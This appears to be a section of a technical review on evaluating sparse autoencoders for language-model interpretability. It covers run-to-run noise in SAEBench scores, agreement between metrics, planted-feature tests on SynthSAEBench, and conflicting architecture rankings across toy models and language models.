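In simulations with pure noise, this share exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so he used 20% as the threshold for a reliable difference.

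| Score | Version | Training run | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of latents that ever activate | 78% | 0% | 22% |
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, Disentangle | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% |

Only seven of the 34 scores met the criterion. Four of them need no labels. These are the two in the table, plus explained variance and the cosine similarity between activations and their reconstructions. The other three were sae-probes with k = 1, sae-probes with k = 5, and RAVEL's Disentangle score.

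The run-to-run column matters most when reading a paper with one training run per method. For sparse probing with one latent, 71% of the variance came from the training run, so a researcher who trained each version once and chose the one with the best score would mostly be choosing a lucky run. On nine of the 34 scores, a different version did best in each of the three sets of runs. Chanin doesn't treat this count as separate evidence, because if the four versions were equally good, this would happen on a given score 38% of the time.

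The experiment can't rule out that the four versions are equally good, in which case a sound test shouldn't separate them. It does show that most of SAEBench's scores give no usable guidance for a decision of this size.

### When the metrics agree

If several scores measured the same underlying quality, they should put SAEs in a similar order. Chanin checked this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. For four SAEs, it is

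$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{10},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of SAE $i$.

He left out scores whose jitter exceeded the differences between SAEs and averaged the correlation over all pairs of the remaining scores. The average was +0.44 among the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but +0.08, or practically no agreement, among the four Matryoshka versions. Even ordinary sparse probing with k = 1 and with k = 10 had a correlation of −0.4. Four SAEs ranked 1, 2, 3, 4 by one score and 2, 4, 3, 1 by the other would give this value, with the last SAE moving to first place.

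With only four SAEs, each correlation is crude, and the second average comes from one training run per version. The first average may also be inflated, because many of the scores are variants of one another, such as SCR with 5 and with 10 latents. But the drop fits the variance results. SAEBench's tests can usually rank designs that differ a lot, but rank similar ones almost at random.

This broadly supports SAEBench's ranking, but not all the evidence for it. Matryoshka leads on five tests. Its lead on sparse probing is small, and its leads on SCR and TPP come from tests whose scores can fall as training continues. Its leads on RAVEL and absorption are better supported, though Chanin did not audit the absorption test.

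### Why reconstruction error separates SAEs so well

Reconstruction error has statistical advantages. An evaluator can average it over any number of tokens and doesn't need labels, trained probes or a selection of latents, each of which would add noise. It is also the main quantity that training reduces, so a change to the architecture or the loss tends to shift it in the same direction in every run.

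Reconstruction error still doesn't measure whether latents match features. In Chanin's Matryoshka experiment, every training run gave the same order: reconstruction was best with one nested dictionary size per step and got steadily worse with two, three and four. This is expected because each extra size requires the early latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, which makes the full dictionary's reconstruction somewhat worse. The error measures this decline very precisely, but it doesn't show whether the extra constraint produces better latents.

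sae-probes with k = 5 suggests that it might. By that score, the version with two sizes per step was best in all three sets of runs. The most repeatable score and one of the more repeatable labeled tests thus consistently favor different SAEs. A researcher who relied on reconstruction because it is less noisy would choose the version that sae-probes ranks lower, and would do so every time.

### How large the gaps are in recent work

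Two papers from October 2026 report labeled tests over several training runs. Both replace the SAE's encoder with a procedure that works out the active latents separately for each activation. Suppose two latents have unit-length directions with a dot product of 0.6, and the activation is exactly the first direction. A simple encoder that takes dot products gives 1 for the first latent and 0.6 for the second. An iterative procedure can subtract the first latent's contribution, which is the whole activation, leaving nothing for the second.

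*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao et al., 2026) introduces BeFOND, a method that gives each latent a probability of being active and updates all the probabilities repeatedly, so that overlapping latents suppress one another. BeFOND also rescales the dictionary's learning updates to compensate for how rarely some latents are active. With ordinary gradient descent, a latent active on 0.1% of tokens gets updates that are on average a hundred times smaller than those of a latent active on 10%.

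They trained on layer 12 activations of Gemma-2-2B over 50 million tokens, with five runs of each baseline and three of BeFOND. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over training runs. The sae-probes rows show accuracy with one latent, and the RAVEL rows show the Disentangle score.

| Latents | Test | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | BeFOND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | sae-probes | 0.767 ± 0.002 | 0.768 ± 0.003 | 0.771 ± 0.004 |
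| | RAVEL | 0.729 ± 0.005 | 0.731 ± 0.003 | 0.786 ± 0.002 |
| 65,000 | sae-probes | 0.770 ± 0.003 | 0.772 ± 0.001 | 0.776 ± 0.004 |
| | RAVEL | 0.745 ± 0.005 | 0.737 ± 0.004 | 0.814 ± 0.000 |
| 131,000 | sae-probes | 0.773 ± 0.002 | 0.773 ± 0.004 | 0.785 ± 0.002 |
| | RAVEL | 0.751 ± 0.003 | 0.739 ± 0.002 | 0.816 ± 0.001 |
| 524,000 | sae-probes | 0.773 ± 0.004 | 0.774 ± 0.002 | 0.789 ± 0.002 |
| | RAVEL | 0.748 ± 0.004 | 0.743 ± 0.003 | 0.827 ± 0.001 |

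On sae-probes, BatchTopK and Matryoshka never differ by more than 0.002. With 65,000 latents, the pooled standard deviation is about 0.0022, so the threshold for five runs is 0.003, which is larger than the gap. If the gap and the spread stayed the same, the gap would exceed the threshold with about eleven training runs of each method.

On RAVEL, BatchTopK leads by 0.008 at 65,000 latents, where the threshold is 0.007, and by 0.012 at 131,000 latents, where it is 0.004. Vafaii and colleagues chose the L0 with the best average score for each method, which was between 400 and 800 for these results. SAEBench instead found Matryoshka ahead, but at an L0 of 40 to 200 and often not above that. A claim that one architecture beats another on RAVEL is therefore incomplete without the L0.

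BeFOND has a clear lead on RAVEL of at least 0.055 at every size, many times the spread between runs. Its lead on sae-probes is less certain. With three runs of one method and five of the other, a gap must exceed 1.79 pooled standard deviations to pass the threshold. BeFOND's lead over Matryoshka does so at 131,000 and 524,000 latents but not at the two smaller sizes. The ranking on sae-probes also depends on the statistic. With 16,000 latents, BeFOND has the highest accuracy but a lower AUC than BatchTopK (0.781 against 0.798). When the probe uses five latents instead of one, the methods' accuracies are closer at the largest size, and BeFOND's lead of 0.003 is within the noise.

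The standard deviations in the table also show why reseed noise isn't enough for judging a method. Re-evaluating an SAE changed its RAVEL score by about 0.001, but retraining a BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAE changed it by 0.002 to 0.005. With a standard deviation of 0.004, a comparison of single training runs would need a gap of about 0.016. Ghosh and colleagues found a drop of about that size in a ReLU SAE's RAVEL score with more training data, so the drop isn't good evidence that the extra data did harm. Their probing scores are similarly uneven. For another ReLU SAE, accuracy with one latent went from 0.791 to 0.775 and then to 0.805 as the training data grew from 5 to 25 to 50 million activations.

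The other paper from October 2026 is about getting the same dictionary from every training run. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, propose a method called ConSDL, which finds the latent strengths for each activation by solving

$$\min_{h \ge 0}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - W_D h - b_D \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1 .$$

It then re-estimates the strengths of the selected latents without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. While learning the dictionary, it also penalizes latents that are active together and have nearly the same direction.

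Choi and colleagues ran sae-probes on SAEs with about 12,000 latents and an L0 near 128 for Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small, with three training runs per method. The average AUC with one latent was between 0.70 and 0.73 on Pythia-160M for ConSDL and five of the six baselines, and 0.74 or 0.75 on GPT-2 small. The sixth baseline, Matching Pursuit, was clearly worse, at 0.67 on both models. The standard deviations all round to 0.00, so they are below 0.005 and the threshold for three runs is at most 0.011. A difference of 0.03 is therefore real, but a difference of 0.01 between rounded scores is only weak evidence that one method is better.

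These methods differ much more in how similar their dictionaries are across training runs. Choi and colleagues matched the latents of separate runs and measured the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. ConSDL averaged 0.84 over two language models and two image models, 17.6% above the average baseline. The correlation between its matched latents' strengths was 0.78, 35.9% above the average baseline. Matching Pursuit came close to ConSDL on decoder directions despite having the worst probing scores on text, so a method can learn similar dictionaries on each run and still be poor for reading concepts from a few latents.

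### Running a fair comparison

A comparison of two methods should go roughly as follows. The first few steps draw on SAEBench's advice to practitioners, and the rest follow from the noise measurements above.

1. Decide in advance which score, language model, layer and range of L0 the claim concerns, so that the comparison isn't the best of many.
2. Train the new method and a strong baseline on the same data in the same order, with the same number of latents and similar effort spent on tuning.
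3. Cover several values of L0 between 20 and 200, and compare SAEs by the L0 they actually reached. A method that wins only because its SAEs are less sparse has not improved on the baseline.
4. Train each method at least three times at each L0, and preferably five. Evaluate every SAE with its own random seed, so that the spread includes both training and evaluation noise.
5. Use sae-probes with one and five latents, reporting AUC as well as accuracy, and RAVEL with Cause and Isolation shown separately. Report reconstruction too, as a description of the SAE and not as evidence about its features.
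6. Leave SCR and TPP out of the main claim, as Chanin advises. If they appear at all, show several numbers of ablated latents.
7. Compute the pooled standard deviation over training runs. Call a gap reliable only if it exceeds 2.27 standard deviations with three runs of each method, or 1.46 with five, and check that it has the same sign at neighboring values of L0.
8. Repeat the comparison on a second language model before making a claim about the method in general.

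Repeating the evaluation is enough to choose between two finished SAEs, but a claim about a method requires repeating the training. Comparing two methods at three values of L0, with five training runs for each combination, requires 30 SAEs. Chanin's SAEs with 32,768 latents each took about three hours to train on 300 million tokens with one high-end GPU, so training 30 of them would take about 90 GPU-hours.

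## Checking the tests themselves on planted features

A test that gives consistent results can still measure the wrong thing. An evaluator can check whether a high score means that an SAE has found a model's features only if they already know how good the SAE is, which requires planted features. Chanin ran artificial versions of three SAEBench tests (sparse probing, TPP and SCR) on SAEs of known quality.

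Sparse probing is easy to adapt to planted features because it needs only activations and labels. The question "is this person a nurse?" is replaced with "is planted feature 1,347 active?", and the experimenter knows the correct answer for every activation. TPP also needs several mutually exclusive classes, and SCR needs two cues that can occur together or separately, so the planted features have to depend on one another in realistic ways. Chanin couldn't adapt RAVEL, which needs a language model to complete prompts after the swap, or automated interpretability, which needs real text.

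### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Chanin used SynthSAEBench, the generator he built with Garriga-Alonso. Its standard version has 16,384 planted features, each with a random direction of length 1 in a 768-dimensional space. To make an activation, the generator chooses which features are active, gives each one a strength and adds up their directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{16384} c_i f_i + b, \qquad c_i = z_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i).$$

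Here $f_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a fixed offset, and $z_i$ is 1 if the feature is active and 0 otherwise. The random number $\varepsilon_i$ makes the feature's strength vary around its mean $\mu_i$, which falls from 5 for the most common feature to 4 for the rarest. On average, 34 features are active at once.

With so many directions in so few dimensions, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbor. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion features would overlap about this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The most common feature occurs in 40% of activations and the rarest in 0.05%.

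Most of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, four below it, 16 on the next level and 64 on the lowest. A child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. For example, "nurse" and "dentist" could be siblings under "health worker". A child's strength is also scaled in proportion to its parent's. If the child's initial strength is 4 and the parent has a strength of 6 instead of its usual 5, the child's final strength is 4 × 6/5 = 4.8.

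The generator also adds correlations between features in different trees. It draws one number per feature from correlated normal distributions and makes the feature active if its number exceeds a threshold. For a feature that should occur 10% of the time, the threshold is 1.28. With the published settings, the correlation between two of these numbers is typically about 0.05, so most of the dependence between features comes from the trees.

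SAEs for this benchmark have only 4,096 latents because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Chanin assumes the SAEs learn the 4,096 most common features, which are all 2,688 features on the top three levels of the trees and 1,408 of the 8,192 features on the lowest level. About 25 of the 34 active features in an average activation are among these 4,096.

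### GT-MCC and GT-F1

GT-MCC measures how closely an SAE's decoder directions match the planted ones. It pairs each decoder direction $d_j$ with a different planted feature, choosing the pairs that make the total similarity as large as possible, and takes the average:

$$\text{GT-MCC} = \frac{1}{4096} \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} |d_j \cdot f_i| .$$

Suppose an SAE has only two latents, and there are three planted features with these cosine similarities:

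| | Nurse | Dentist | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Latent 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both latents are closest to "nurse", but only one can be paired with it. If latent 1 is paired with "nurse", the best remaining match for latent 2 is "teacher", and the total is 1.1. If latent 2 is paired with "nurse" and latent 1 with "dentist", the total is higher, at 1.5, so GT-MCC is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. Without the one-to-one rule, both latents would be matched to "nurse" and the average would be 0.85, even though the dictionary has no good direction for dentists.

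GT-F1 measures whether latents fire when their matching planted features are active. Each latent is scored as a classifier for its best-matching feature, and the F1 scores are averaged. Suppose the feature "nurse" is active in 100 activations, and its latent fires on 90 of them and on 30 others. Precision is 90/120 = 0.75, recall is 90/100 = 0.9, and F1 is 0.82.

An SAE can do well on one score and badly on the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that raising a BatchTopK SAE's L0 from 20 to 25 lowers GT-F1 from 0.82 to 0.73 but leaves GT-MCC at about 0.75. At the higher L0, latents fire more often when their features are absent, but the decoder directions hardly change. Shuffling the decoder also leaves GT-MCC unchanged, because the dictionary still contains the same directions even though each latent now adds the wrong one.

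In practice, SAEs can't be expected to reach 1 on either score. Logistic regression probes trained on the raw activations with correct labels have an average F1 of 0.974. The practical limit for GT-MCC seems to be lower. In a comment on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a post about improving SAEs on this benchmark, its author reports that a decoder with 4,096 latents reached a GT-MCC of only about 0.87, even when given the true feature strengths during training.

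A likely reason is that features without a latent affect the directions of those that have one. Suppose "nurse" has a latent but its child "pediatric nurse" doesn't, and the child is active half the time that "nurse" is, with the same strength. The direction that reconstructs best is then $f_{\text{nurse}} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\text{pediatric}}$. If the two planted directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity between this direction and "nurse" is $1/\sqrt{1.25}$, or 0.89, even if the latent fires at exactly the right times.

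### The SAEs and the artificial tasks

Chanin trained 35 SAEs, using five architectures (ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit) at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Their GT-MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. He added three damaged versions of a JumpReLU SAE, one with a shuffled decoder and two with random weights.

He also built an oracle from the 4,096 most common features. Its decoder contains their exact directions and its encoder returns their exact strengths, so both GT-MCC and GT-F1 are 1. An ordinary SAE is unlikely to match this encoder. For a simpler generator with noise, Vafaii and colleagues prove that an encoder that takes one weighted sum per latent can't compute the exact probability that a feature is active if the feature's direction partly overlaps another's.

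| Test | Artificial version | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Predict whether a planted feature, or a combination of two or three, is active | 92 |
| TPP | Separate four siblings from the lowest level of a tree, which stand in for professions | 60 groups |
| SCR | Remove an unwanted feature from a biased probe for a wanted feature in a different tree | 9, 11 and 12 pairs in three random draws |

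The combinations imitate concepts for which a language model has no single feature, such as "is letter L". One such combination is "feature 17 and feature 1,098 are both active".

The negative controls use features outside the assumed dictionary. They include some sparse probing tasks, such as predicting feature 12,492, and half of the TPP groups. SCR has no such control because it needs at least 100 activations with each combination of the two cues, and features outside the dictionary are too rare to occur together that often.

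Their rarity may also affect the other controls. Each draw of tasks uses 60,000 activations, and a feature with the minimum rate of 0.05% appears in about 30 of them. Chanin aimed for 512 positive training examples per probing task and 2,000 examples per TPP class, so tasks on the rarest features must have had far fewer than intended. A low correlation on these tasks could partly reflect noisy scores.

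### How well the scores follow GT-MCC

For each test, Chanin calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the trained SAEs' scores and their GT-MCC.

| Test and concepts | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features in the dictionary | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations in the dictionary | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| Sparse probing, combinations partly outside it | +0.55 | +0.65 | +0.82 |
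| Control: single features outside it | +0.01 | +0.23 | +0.19 |
| Control: combinations outside it | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.22 |

| Test and concepts | 10 latents ablated | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, groups in the dictionary | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Control: TPP, groups outside it | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |
| SCR, pairs in the dictionary | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 35 independent SAEs, a correlation between about −0.33 and +0.33 could easily be due to chance. At some settings, including TPP with 100 latents, Chanin's sweeps use only 15 of the SAEs, which widens this range to about ±0.52. SAEs that share an architecture aren't fully independent, so the true ranges are probably wider.

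### Sparse probing follows decoder quality until it reaches its ceiling

Sparse probing does well here. Its correlation with GT-MCC is between +0.48 and +0.87 on all concepts that lie at least partly in the dictionary, and near zero or negative on the controls.

Sparse probing follows GT-MCC, which is surprising because sparse probing uses only the encoder and GT-MCC depends only on the decoder. Sparse probing's correlation with GT-F1, which does depend on the encoder, is weaker, between −0.22 and +0.52 on the same concepts. Chanin attributes this to the probe's ability to ignore weak firing on the wrong activations. Such firing lowers GT-F1 but not GT-MCC. Sparse probing and GT-MCC therefore both tolerate latents that fire too often, which are more common at high L0.

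This explanation leaves open how much of the correlation comes from L0 itself. In Chanin's experiment, GT-MCC rises slightly or stays level as L0 increases, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that a higher L0 also improved probes on language models. Pooling SAEs with different L0 values could therefore produce a positive correlation even if sparse probing were poor at ranking SAEs with the same L0. Computing the correlation separately at each L0 would help, but each correlation would then be based on only five SAEs.

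The test is also poor at distinguishing good SAEs from very good ones. With k = 16, accuracy on single features in the dictionary was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, so the correlation of +0.49 depends on differences of less than 0.01. Combinations are probably harder to predict, which would explain why their correlation at k = 16 is much higher. Scores on language-model concepts are usually further below the maximum. For example, the public SAE with 65,000 latents scored 0.80 on sae-probes with k = 5. But an average score can include tasks that every SAE solves, and those tasks don't help to rank SAEs.

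### TPP follows the wrong concepts

With 10 latents ablated, which Chanin treats as the usual setting, TPP has almost no correlation with GT-MCC on features in the dictionary (−0.03) and a moderate one on features outside it (+0.42). A valid test should show the reverse. Chanin suggests that TPP responds to how an SAE mixes features in the dictionary with features outside it, rather than directly to the SAE's quality.

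TPP's correlation with GT-F1 is even worse, at −0.69, so SAEs whose latents fire more accurately tend to score lower on TPP. One possible cause is that the same probe selects the latents and measures the damage, as Shi and colleagues also point out. An SAE that activates too many latents has a low GT-F1 but gives that probe more latents to choose from. Chanin's experiment doesn't test this explanation.

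The choice of groups may also have put TPP at a disadvantage. Every group comes from the lowest level of a tree, so the groups in the dictionary are among the 1,408 rarest features that the SAEs are assumed to learn. Some SAEs may have missed these features altogether. The result is therefore weaker evidence about how TPP performs on common concepts, such as widespread professions.

### SCR reverses as more latents are ablated

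SCR's correlation with GT-MCC is +0.65 when 10 latents are ablated, about the same as for sparse probing with one latent. Chanin's sweep, which uses fewer SAEs at some settings, also gives a positive correlation at 20 latents, SAEBench's main setting. But the correlation is −0.31 at 50 latents and −0.64 at 500, so better SAEs tend to get lower scores at those settings.

A plausible reason, which Chanin doesn't test, is that a good SAE needs only a few latents to represent the unwanted feature. Once an evaluator has zeroed those, zeroing hundreds more can only remove other information, including some about the wanted feature. An SAE that spreads the unwanted feature across many latents would still benefit from zeroing more. The best number to zero would then depend on the SAE, so no fixed number would be fair to all of them.

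Even with 10 latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than the oracle. This is a problem with SCR, because the oracle perfectly separates all the features in its dictionary, so the trained SAEs can't have separated them better. They may have scored higher because they mix features. Suppose the unwanted feature has children outside the dictionary. These children reveal when the unwanted feature is active, and the oracle leaves them untouched because they are part of its reconstruction error. A trained SAE may have mixed them into the latent for the unwanted feature, in which case zeroing that latent also removes part of them. SCR would then reward SAEs for mixing features, when it should measure how well they separate them.

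The correlation with GT-MCC also depends on the batch size used to train the biased probe and on which pairs are drawn. Chanin varied the batch size using a single draw of pairs, with the oracle and the damaged SAEs included. The correlation was +0.79 at SAEBench's batch size of 16 and +0.54 at 64. For the same SAEs at a batch size of 16, the average over three draws was +0.64.

### Three variants of the generator

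To see whether these results depend on the generator's settings, Chanin repeated the tests on three variants. In the first, every feature is half as common. In the second, every feature is 1.5 times as common. In the third, the standard deviation of feature strengths is 2.5 times as large. He trained only five SAEs on each variant and used one draw of tasks. The table shows correlations with GT-MCC among trained SAEs, with 10 latents ablated for SCR.

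| Test | Standard generator | Half as common | 1.5 times as common | More variable strengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features in the dictionary, k = 16 | +0.49 | 0.00 | +1.00 | +0.90 |
| SCR | +0.65 | +0.30 | −0.10 | +0.90 |

Chanin argues that the range for SCR, from +0.90 to −0.10, is too wide to be noise in the choice of tasks, and cites it as a reason to avoid the test. This evidence is weak because each correlation is based on only five SAEs. A correlation of +0.90 then means that the two orders differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbors. Of the 120 possible orders, five have a correlation of at least +0.90, so a meaningless score would reach this level about 4% of the time. By a rough standard calculation, a gap this wide between two correlations would occur more than one time in ten even if SCR worked equally well on both variants. Picking the highest and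 lowest of several results makes a wide gap even more likely.

Sparse probing varies just as much, from 0.00 to +1.00. Chanin attributes the zero to GT-MCC, which doesn't rise or fall steadily with L0 on that variant, and he doesn't count it against sparse probing. He may be right, but sparse probing still failed to rank those five SAEs. The correlation rises to +0.68 when he includes the damaged SAEs and the oracle, which shows only that sparse probing can distinguish very bad and perfect SAEs from ordinary ones. Stronger evidence against SCR comes from the standard generator, where the negative correlation at 500 latents is based on 35 SAEs, and from the decline in SCR scores during training on Gemma-2-2B.

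In the variants, the negative controls for sparse probing also depended on how common the features were. With the damaged SAEs and the oracle included, the correlation on single features outside the dictionary was +0.13 when features were half as common, but +0.73 when they were 1.5 times as common and +0.67 when their strengths varied more. According to Chanin, this happens because a probe can detect a missing feature through related latents if the feature occurs often enough. On a language model, a good probing score for "nurse" might therefore come from latents for related concepts even if the SAE has no latent for nurses.

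### Tests and assumptions that remain unchecked

Chanin recommends reporting RAVEL's Disentangle score and automated interpretability because they have little reseed noise and improve during training, but he couldn't compare either with planted features. Shi and colleagues object that low noise alone doesn't show that a score measures feature recovery, and point out that SAEs with frozen random parts score almost as well as trained ones on both tests. Chanin also left out absorption because he considers it a diagnostic for one specific fault, not a measure of overall quality. He tested only one artificial version of sparse probing, so his results can't show whether sae-probes follows planted features better than SAEBench's original version. He prefers sae-probes because of its behavior on language models.

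All the planted-feature results come from one generator and close variants of it, and the audit's author helped build that generator. This doesn't make the results wrong, and Chanin has published the code and the SAEs, but a test on an independently designed generator would be stronger evidence. The generator that Korznikov and colleagues used would be a good candidate because it is very different. It has 3,200 independent features in only 100 dimensions, and by a rough estimate, the closest neighbors have a cosine similarity of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. However, it has no trees, so it has no natural groups of siblings for TPP.

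Every variant of SynthSAEBench also assumes that each feature is a single direction, though Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some concepts in language models may not be. They also point out that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly those features are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so the two researchers had to choose these settings without real values. Real networks may also have other properties that nobody has thought to include.

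*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* gives a practical reason to vary the generator. Its author had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, run experiments on the standard version of SynthSAEBench, which raised the best GT-F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and the best GT-MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. The author suspects that some of the gain comes from fitting that generator too closely. One of the changes was an encoder that corrects its first estimate of the latents. It seemed to fail on language models at the correction strength that worked best on planted features.

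## Comparing the order of methods in toy models and language models

Testing a new architecture on planted features is quick and gives exact scores. An SAE trains on artificial activations in less than half an hour. But these tests are a good way to choose an architecture only if the one that recovers the most planted features also does best on language models. The published rankings agree about several architectures, but one group of researchers found nearly the opposite order, partly on the same artificial data.

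### Rankings that agree

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best GT-MCC and GT-F1, which measure feature recovery, despite reconstructing poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed best but scored poorly on both measures. JumpReLU and BatchTopK were in between and nearly tied.

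This resembles SAEBench's ranking, in which Matryoshka leads on several labeled tests but reconstructs slightly worse than its rivals, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK are hard to tell apart. SAEBench didn't include Matching Pursuit, but *Training Matching Pursuit SAEs on LLMs* (Chanin, 2025) compared it with BatchTopK and Matryoshka on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAEs had about 32,000 latents and an L0 of about 85 or 265, and were trained on 300 million tokens. At both L0 values, Matching Pursuit explained the most variance and Matryoshka the least. On sae-probes, Matching Pursuit did worse than both rivals, whether the probes used one latent or 16. It also had much more absorption than the other two, and Matryoshka had the least.

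Chanin cautions that this analysis was not rigorous, and it involved only three Matching Pursuit SAEs. He left out SCR and TPP because Matching Pursuit made them too slow to run. But Matching Pursuit also had the lowest probing scores in Choi and colleagues' comparison, which used three training runs per method.

Supervised probes also beat SAEs in both settings. On SynthSAEBench, logistic regression on the raw activations has an average F1 of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE. Every label in SynthSAEBench is a planted feature, so this gap can't arise because a labeled concept isn't one of the model's features, as might happen with a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned a separate threshold for each probe to maximize its F1, but they counted a latent as active whenever its value was above zero. This favors the probes and may explain some of the gap.

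### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs well and recovers little

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) introduced Matching Pursuit SAEs to handle hierarchies of features, which should have reduced absorption. A small example shows how the procedure can increase it instead. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are unit vectors at right angles, and the activation on the word "short" is their sum. One latent has the direction for "starts with S", and another has absorbed it and points halfway between the two directions. The dot products with the activation are 1 for the first latent and 1.41 for the merged one. Matching Pursuit picks the merged latent and subtracts its contribution, which leaves nothing, so the "starts with S" latent stays inactive. Matching Pursuit therefore suppresses that latent on "short" automatically, whereas an ordinary encoder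 has to learn to do so.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a second problem when they changed the number of dimensions in their generator from 768 to values between 256 and 1,536. With fewer dimensions, the 16,384 directions overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other architectures explained less variance, but Matching Pursuit explained more, even though its GT-MCC and GT-F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that Matching Pursuit exploits the overlap to improve reconstruction without learning the planted features.

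A rough calculation shows how this is possible. If a dictionary contains 4,096 random directions unrelated to the data, the best-fitting direction in 768 dimensions accounts for about 1.8% of an activation's squared length. Matching Pursuit then fits the remainder in the same way, and 25 picks account for about 36%. In 256 dimensions, each pick accounts for about 5.5% of what remains, and 25 picks account for about 76%. When a dictionary has many more directions than the space has dimensions, a procedure that searches again after every pick can therefore reconstruct much of an activation with meaningless latents.

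Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may explain why simple encoders are so hard to beat. But a more flexible encoder can do better. BeFOND, which also finds the active latents in several steps, had a clear lead on RAVEL.

### A different order on independent features

Korznikov and colleagues' toy model, which had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, gave a very different ranking. When the features were equally common, TopK recovered nearly all of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none. When frequencies were unequal, TopK still led by a large margin, and Matryoshka found slightly more of the moderately common features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU did but missed some of the most common ones.

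This toy model is much more crowded than SynthSAEBench. Suppose an encoder reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction. If the feature is absent, the result should be zero, but the active features overlap with it and add noise. Relative to a typical feature's strength, the standard deviation of this noise is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{D}},$$

where $n$ is the number of active features and $D$ the number of dimensions. This is $\sqrt{20/100} = 0.45$ in the toy model and $\sqrt{34/768} = 0.21$ on SynthSAEBench. In the toy model, about 40 absent features would look at least as strong as a typical active one, although only about 20 features are really active. On SynthSAEBench, this would almost never happen.

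The crowding makes the task hard but doesn't explain why TopK succeeds. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on active latents, which leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. The limit doesn't match the data especially well, because TopK always activates 20 latents, while the number of active features varies and is exactly 20 on only about 9% of activations. BatchTopK can vary the number of latents it uses from one activation to the next, so it should be able to fit the data better. Its failure may therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from what the architecture can represent.

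### Conflicting results on the same generator

Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four architectures on SynthSAEBench. They measured feature recovery by the mean maximum cosine similarity, which compares each direction with its closest match without requiring one-to-one matches.

| Architecture | Variance explained, L0 of 20 | Similarity, L0 of 20 | Variance explained, L0 of 100 | Similarity, L0 of 100 |
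|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

TopK is far ahead and Matryoshka is last. Reconstruction and feature recovery also rank the architectures in the same order at an L0 of 20. At an L0 of 100, the two rankings differ only in the order of JumpReLU and BatchTopK, which are nearly tied. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results, the architecture that reconstructed best was among the worst at recovering features.

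Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK, so its lead in the table doesn't contradict their results. Their ranking of the other three architectures, which puts Matryoshka first, does conflict with the table. The scores differ too. At an L0 of 20, BatchTopK had a GT-MCC of about 0.75 in their experiments, but its similarity in the table is only 0.322.

| | Original SynthSAEBench results | Results that include TopK |
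|---|---|---|
| L0 | 15 to 45 | 20 and 100 |
| Latents | 4,096 | Not stated |
| Training data | 200 million activations | Not stated |
| Feature recovery | One-to-one matches | Closest matches |
| Training settings | Tuned for SynthSAEBench | Carried over from the toy model with independent features |

The difference in L0 can't be the main cause. On average, 34 planted features are active, so an L0 of 100 is about three times too high, but an L0 of 20 is within the range that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested.

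The number of latents could matter a lot, depending on how the similarity is averaged. Suppose the average covers all 16,384 planted features and the SAE has 4,096 latents, or one for every four features. If the features were at right angles, the average could be at most $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$, which is reached when each latent is shared equally by four features. The planted directions overlap slightly, which raises this limit, but not to TopK's 0.825. So either the SAEs had more than 4,096 latents or the average covers the latents instead of the features.

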